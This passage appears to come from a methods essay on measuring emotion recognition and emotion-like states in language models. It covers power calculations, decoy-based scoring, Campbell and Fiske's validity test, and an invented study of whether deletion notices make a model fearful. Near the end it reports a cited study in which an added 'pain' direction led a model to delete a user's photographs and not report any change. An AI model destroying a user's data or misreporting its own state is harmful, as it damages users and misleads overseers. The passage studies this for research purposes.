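The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The second bracket measures how much the scores vary by chance, and 0.1 is the difference to detect. Each format covers four cells, so the study needs about 88 messages per cell, or 1,056 in all. Three separate studies of format, source and instruction would need about 2,500 messages for the same precision. The combined design needs fewer because each answer counts towards all three comparisons.

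The combined design is much weaker at detecting interactions, such as whether free response lowers scores more for natural messages than for messages written on request. An interaction is a difference between two differences. Each difference is estimated from only half the messages, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one from the other doubles the variance again. Detecting a 10-point interaction therefore requires four times as many messages, more than 4,200.

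Three formats also allow three comparisons, each of which could produce a false positive. The researchers can either name one main comparison in advance, or divide the 5% false-positive risk by three and use about 1,400 messages.

When the respondent is a model, each message can go through every format in a new conversation, so the study needs far fewer messages. If the model gets 15% of messages right only with the list and 5% only with free response, about 155 messages are enough to detect the 10-point difference. Reuse doesn't help much with comparing natural messages with requested ones, because that comparison depends on the number of different messages. The analysis must also account for the six answers to each message not being independent. One way is to use a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each item, as Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) describe for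 benchmark results in a report for NIST.

### Scoring free answers without the list

Scoring a free answer by asking someone which of the six words it matches only moves the forced choice from the respondent to the scorer. The scorer would have to classify "hasn't got used to it yet" as sadness.

The scorers see the volunteer's description and the respondent's answer, and say whether both could describe the same feeling. They don't see the list. They don't see the message either, because they might then judge the answer by their own reading of it. Half the pairs are decoys, in which the answer is paired with another volunteer's description of a feeling that was about as pleasant and intense. The scorers don't know which pairs are decoys, and they score answers from all three formats in the same way.

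The decoys show how much credit vague answers are getting. "Bad" could describe almost any unhappy writer, so it will match many decoys as well as the right description. If o is the share of answers that match the right description and d is the share that match a decoy, then

corrected score = (o − d) / (1 − d)

If two people each spend ten seconds on a pair, scoring 1,056 answers will take them about 12 hours in total. Using a language model as the scorer would be cheaper, but it should not be the model under test, and people should check a sample of its judgements.

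Software that scores the list answers also needs checking. If a reply breaks off while the model is still repeating the options, it contains an emotion word but no answer. Hallmen and colleagues test for this by comparing accuracy on replies that name exactly one option with accuracy on all replies. A large gap suggests that the software is producing part of the score.

### Reading the invented results

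The table gives the share of answers that matched the volunteer's description, before correction. "Emotion" and "neutral" refer to the question.

| Invented results | Requested messages, emotion | Requested messages, neutral | Natural messages, emotion | Natural messages, neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List | 88% | 86% | 70% | 68% | 78% |
| List with "none of these" | 84% | 82% | 64% | 62% | 73% |
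| Free response | 80% | 72% | 52% | 40% | 61% |

A press release would probably quote the 88%. The full table permits some conclusions and not others, assuming a different message for every answer.

| Conclusion | Difference and margin of error | Permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| The list gives higher scores than free response | 17 ± 7 points | Yes |
| Requested messages are easier than natural ones | 23 ± 5 points | Yes |
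| Adding "none of these" lowers scores | 5 ± 6 points | Not shown |
| Naming emotion in the question raises scores | 5 ± 6 points | Not shown |
| Free response lowers scores more for natural messages | 12 ± 13 points | Not shown |

The fifth row is the most tempting to overstate. With this many messages, a 12-point interaction could easily be due to chance, even though free response and natural messages clearly seem to make each other's effects worse in the table of results.

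Correcting for vague answers can shrink the format effect. Suppose 35% of list answers matched a decoy, compared with 12% of free answers. The corrected scores are then 66% and 56%, so the gap shrinks from 17 points to 10, with a margin of error of about 9. Part of the list's advantage came from broad words that would also have suited many other writers.

The preregistered claim depends on one cell, in which the model scored 40%. Suppose human readers scored 43% there. With 88 messages, the 3-point gap has a margin of about 15 points, so we can't tell from the study whether the claim is true. The design is good for comparing methods but weak on the question most of the study's audience cares about. The easiest remedy is to test both the model and the human readers on all 528 natural messages under that cell's conditions. If the gap stayed at 3 points, the margin would be about 6, and the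 researchers could rule out the model trailing by 10 points.

### Study two: does the model have an emotion-like state?

The second claim is that news of a model's own deletion puts its Assistant character in a fear-like state, which then affects an unrelated task.

The model works as an office assistant and receives one of five notices. The first is routine. The second announces the model's deletion in emotional language, and the third announces it in plain language, with only a date and a ticket number. The fourth is the same plain notice about another system. The fifth contains contradictory instructions, which should make the model uncertain but not afraid. Uncertainty, like fear, can make people cautious, so it is a more demanding control than a state that has nothing in common with fear.

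*Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) shows how to write emotional material in plain language. Its 96 short scenes, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched, contain no emotion words, sentiment phrases or descriptions of inner states. Each of eight emotions appeared in three subject areas, and 96 neutral scenes covered the same areas. In six small models, a probe separated emotional scenes from neutral ones almost perfectly. Identifying the specific emotion was harder, and accuracy measures for that were 1% to 7% lower than for texts with emotion words. The two sets of texts came from different sources, so the missing words may not explain the whole drop. The risk for study two is that a "fear" probe responds to anything emotionally important.

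The researchers take three measurements of fear and three of uncertainty.

| Method | Fear | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | Fear vector | Uncertainty probe |
| Behaviour | Chooses the safer of two equally good plans | Asks for more information before starting |
| Self-report | Rates how worried it is, from 0 to 9 | Rates how unsure it is, from 0 to 9 |

The researchers have to record the activations before asking for ratings, because the question can change the activations. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, took readings from four probes, including one for happiness, in eight models with up to 27 billion parameters, before and after asking each model to rate itself. The question moved the readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the last reply moved them just as much. Where ratings and probe readings were clearly related,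 the reading from before the question explained only 2% of the variation in ratings, compared with 14% for the reading from after it. In this design, the researchers therefore record the activations at the end of the model's reply to the notice, then make two copies of the conversation. They ask for ratings in one copy and set the unrelated task in the other.

The study needs 1,750 conversations, 350 for each notice. Access is a bigger obstacle than computing time, because outside researchers can usually record activations only in open models.

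### Campbell and Fiske's test

Three measurements that all rise after bad news may not measure fear. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) proposed a test for this problem. Different ways of measuring one trait should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different traits should agree less (discriminant validity). Testing both requires at least two traits and two methods. With only one method, a high correlation between measures of different traits could come from the traits or the method.

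One of their examples used 1934 data on schoolchildren. Classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have measured how much classmates liked a child more than either trait. The word test was also unreliable, so the two measures of courtesy would have correlated at only about 0.48 even if they had measured exactly the same thing.

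To apply the test to the model, the researchers run 225 further conversations that combine three levels of threat with three levels of uncertainty. These are invented correlations between the six measurements, with those for the same state measured in two ways in bold:

| | Fear, rated | Uncertainty, rated | Fear, behaviour | Uncertainty, behaviour | Fear, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, rated | 0.62 | | | | |
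| Fear, behaviour | **0.30** | 0.22 | | | |
| Uncertainty, behaviour | 0.18 | **0.34** | 0.25 | | |
| Fear, activations | **0.45** | 0.40 | **0.28** | 0.15 | |
| Uncertainty, activations | 0.35 | **0.48** | 0.12 | **0.31** | 0.38 |

Campbell and Fiske looked for four things in such a table.

1. The bold correlations should be clearly above zero. All six are.
2. Each bold correlation should be higher than those between different states measured by the same two methods. For example, fear ratings should go with the fear vector (0.45) more than uncertainty ratings do (0.40). They do here, but with 225 conversations a difference of 0.05 could easily be chance.
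3. Each bold correlation should also be higher than those between different states measured by one method. The ratings fail badly, since fear and uncertainty ratings have a correlation of 0.62, higher than any in bold.
4. The states should be related in the same pattern whichever method is used. This needs at least three states, so the researchers would have to add one, such as sadness.

The full table suggests that the ratings mostly reflect something more general than fear, such as how bad the situation sounds. A researcher who had only the correlation of 0.45 might have concluded that the model's reports reflect its inner fear. Martorell and Bianchi found this kind of problem in real models, where a model's rating of a state was most closely related to the probe for that state in only 9 of 32 cases.

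Campbell and Fiske gave no formal significance tests, and measurement noise can make a good measure fail their criteria. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, add such tests and correct for measurement error, but their approach requires measuring each state several times with each method. The extra measurements would be worthwhile here because one choice between two plans provides little information. If a single choice has a reliability of 0.30, the average of ten different choices has a reliability of about 0.81.

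In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted the test to 56 benchmarks and 53 models to see whether benchmarks for the same concept ranked the models similarly. Sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did, and using a language model as the judge had an especially strong effect. One popular bias test produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. Desai and colleagues caution that low agreement can also mean that two benchmarks define a concept differently. They also note that they didn't separate out general ability, which raises scores on many tests.

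Their result suggests an easy addition to study one. The researchers could ask a non-emotional question about each message, such as where the writer was, in the same formats. If the models that do best on the emotion list also do best on the location list, the emotion scores may mostly measure skill with lists.

### What would count against the claim

Before they run study two, the researchers also write down the smallest effect that would matter for each measure. They choose 10 percentage points for behaviour, half a standard deviation for activations and one point for ratings.

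| Measurement | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|
| Activations | The fear vector responds to the model's own deletion less than half a standard deviation more than to another system's |
| Behaviour | Safer choices are less than 10 points more common after the notice about the model itself |
| Self-report | Worry is less than one point higher after the plain notice about the model itself than after the one about another system |
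| Agreement | Measurements of fear agree with one another no better than with measurements of uncertainty |

In the first three rows, the whole margin of error has to lie below the limit. A difference of 5 ± 7 points in behaviour would be inconclusive, because the true difference could be 12.

Suppose these are the results:

| Notice (invented results) | Worry rating | Fear vector, standard deviations above routine | Safer plan chosen |
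|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 1.1 | 0.0 | 50% |
| Own deletion, emotional language | 6.4 | 2.1 | 70% |
| Own deletion, plain language | 2.0 | 1.6 | 64% |
| Another system's deletion, plain language | 1.9 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Contradictory instructions | 1.8 | 0.3 | 53% |

The emotional announcement of the model's own deletion raises all three measurements compared with the routine notice. Researchers who tested only those two conditions would have concluded that the model was frightened. But the plain notices have almost the same effect whichever system is to be deleted. The difference in safer choices is 2 ± 7 points, which rules out a 10-point effect, and the other two differences are also far below their limits, so the claim fails.

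The results still support a weaker claim, that news of a deletion makes the model more cautious in an unrelated task, even without emotional language. Contradictory instructions have much less effect. The model may be representing danger in general, as in the situational explanation of emotion vectors. It could also be afraid for the other system, but that is a new claim. The researchers fixed the rule beforehand so that such claims would need a new study.

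### When the measurements disagree

Real measurements can disagree more sharply than these. Ferrara (2026), in *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, took a direction that earlier researchers had linked to pain and added it to the activations of three open models. A probe could tell this "pain" state from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% to 29% with a sadness direction. But when asked what had changed, the model named pain in none of 2,880 trials.

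The "pain" label may be partly wrong, since the direction made one of the models write words such as "guilty" and "ashamed", and never words for physical pain. But a wrong label can't explain why the standard version of Qwen2.5-32B always reported no change.

A safety team needs to know about anything that makes a model delete photographs, but the strict rule of study two would rule out a pain-like state in Ferrara's models because self-report fails. Researchers should therefore state in the preregistration which claim each pattern of results supports. If activations and behaviour agree but self-report doesn't, they have found a state that influences the model but that the model doesn't report. A change in self-report alone shows only that what the model says has changed.

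Of Ferrara's controls, the most useful for study two gave the model its own altered answer, without the added direction, and asked the same question. The models could also have inferred from the text almost everything they reported correctly. In study two, the researchers could show the conversation to a new copy of the model, present it as someone else's, and ask how worried the assistant seems. If the answers match the self-ratings, the self-ratings provide no evidence of anything beyond the text.

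### Objections

Free-response questions may underestimate a model's understanding of emotion, as they do for people who understand contempt but can't name it. The neutral question makes this worse because it doesn't ask about feelings. Suppose 24 of the 60 percentage points that the model lost in its worst cell came from answers like "He's busy with the move". These answers don't show that the model misread the feeling, so the researchers should count them separately from wrong emotions. In a new conversation, they could also ask the model which of four other situations would cause the same feeling, with wrong options as unpleasant as the right one. If the model does well on that, its difficulty is with naming the emotion or mentioning it unprompted.

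The answer key for natural messages is also uncertain, because writers can misremember or misjudge what they felt. If 20% of their descriptions are wrong and no answer matches them, true scores of 70% and 60% become 56% and 48%. The list still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, and detecting it takes about 610 messages per format instead of 350. The researchers can estimate the size of this problem by asking the writers again a week later and having the scorers compare each writer's two descriptions. If only 80% match, the researchers should not expect any model to reach 100%.

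The hardest objection is that research on human emotion seldom meets this standard, so a strict enough rule in study two might imply that people don't have fear. Campbell and Fiske found few complete tables in the literature of their time, and most of those they examined showed poor validity. People's reports of emotion correlate only modestly with the expected facial expressions.

However, the test assesses whether a set of measurements captures fear, and a failure doesn't prove that fear is absent. With people, we have other reasons to believe fear exists, including our own experience and shared biology. Those reasons don't apply to a language model, and it has learned from human writing how a frightened person would answer, so any argument that it has fear must rely more on the measurements.

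Requiring a model's measures to agree more closely than people's do would still be unfair. To set a realistic target, the researchers could tell 200 volunteers that they may receive a mild electric shock, measure their reported worry, choices and skin conductance, and calculate the correlations among those measures. If the correlations are very low, the researchers should report the model's three results separately, because a combined "fear score" would mean little for people or the model.
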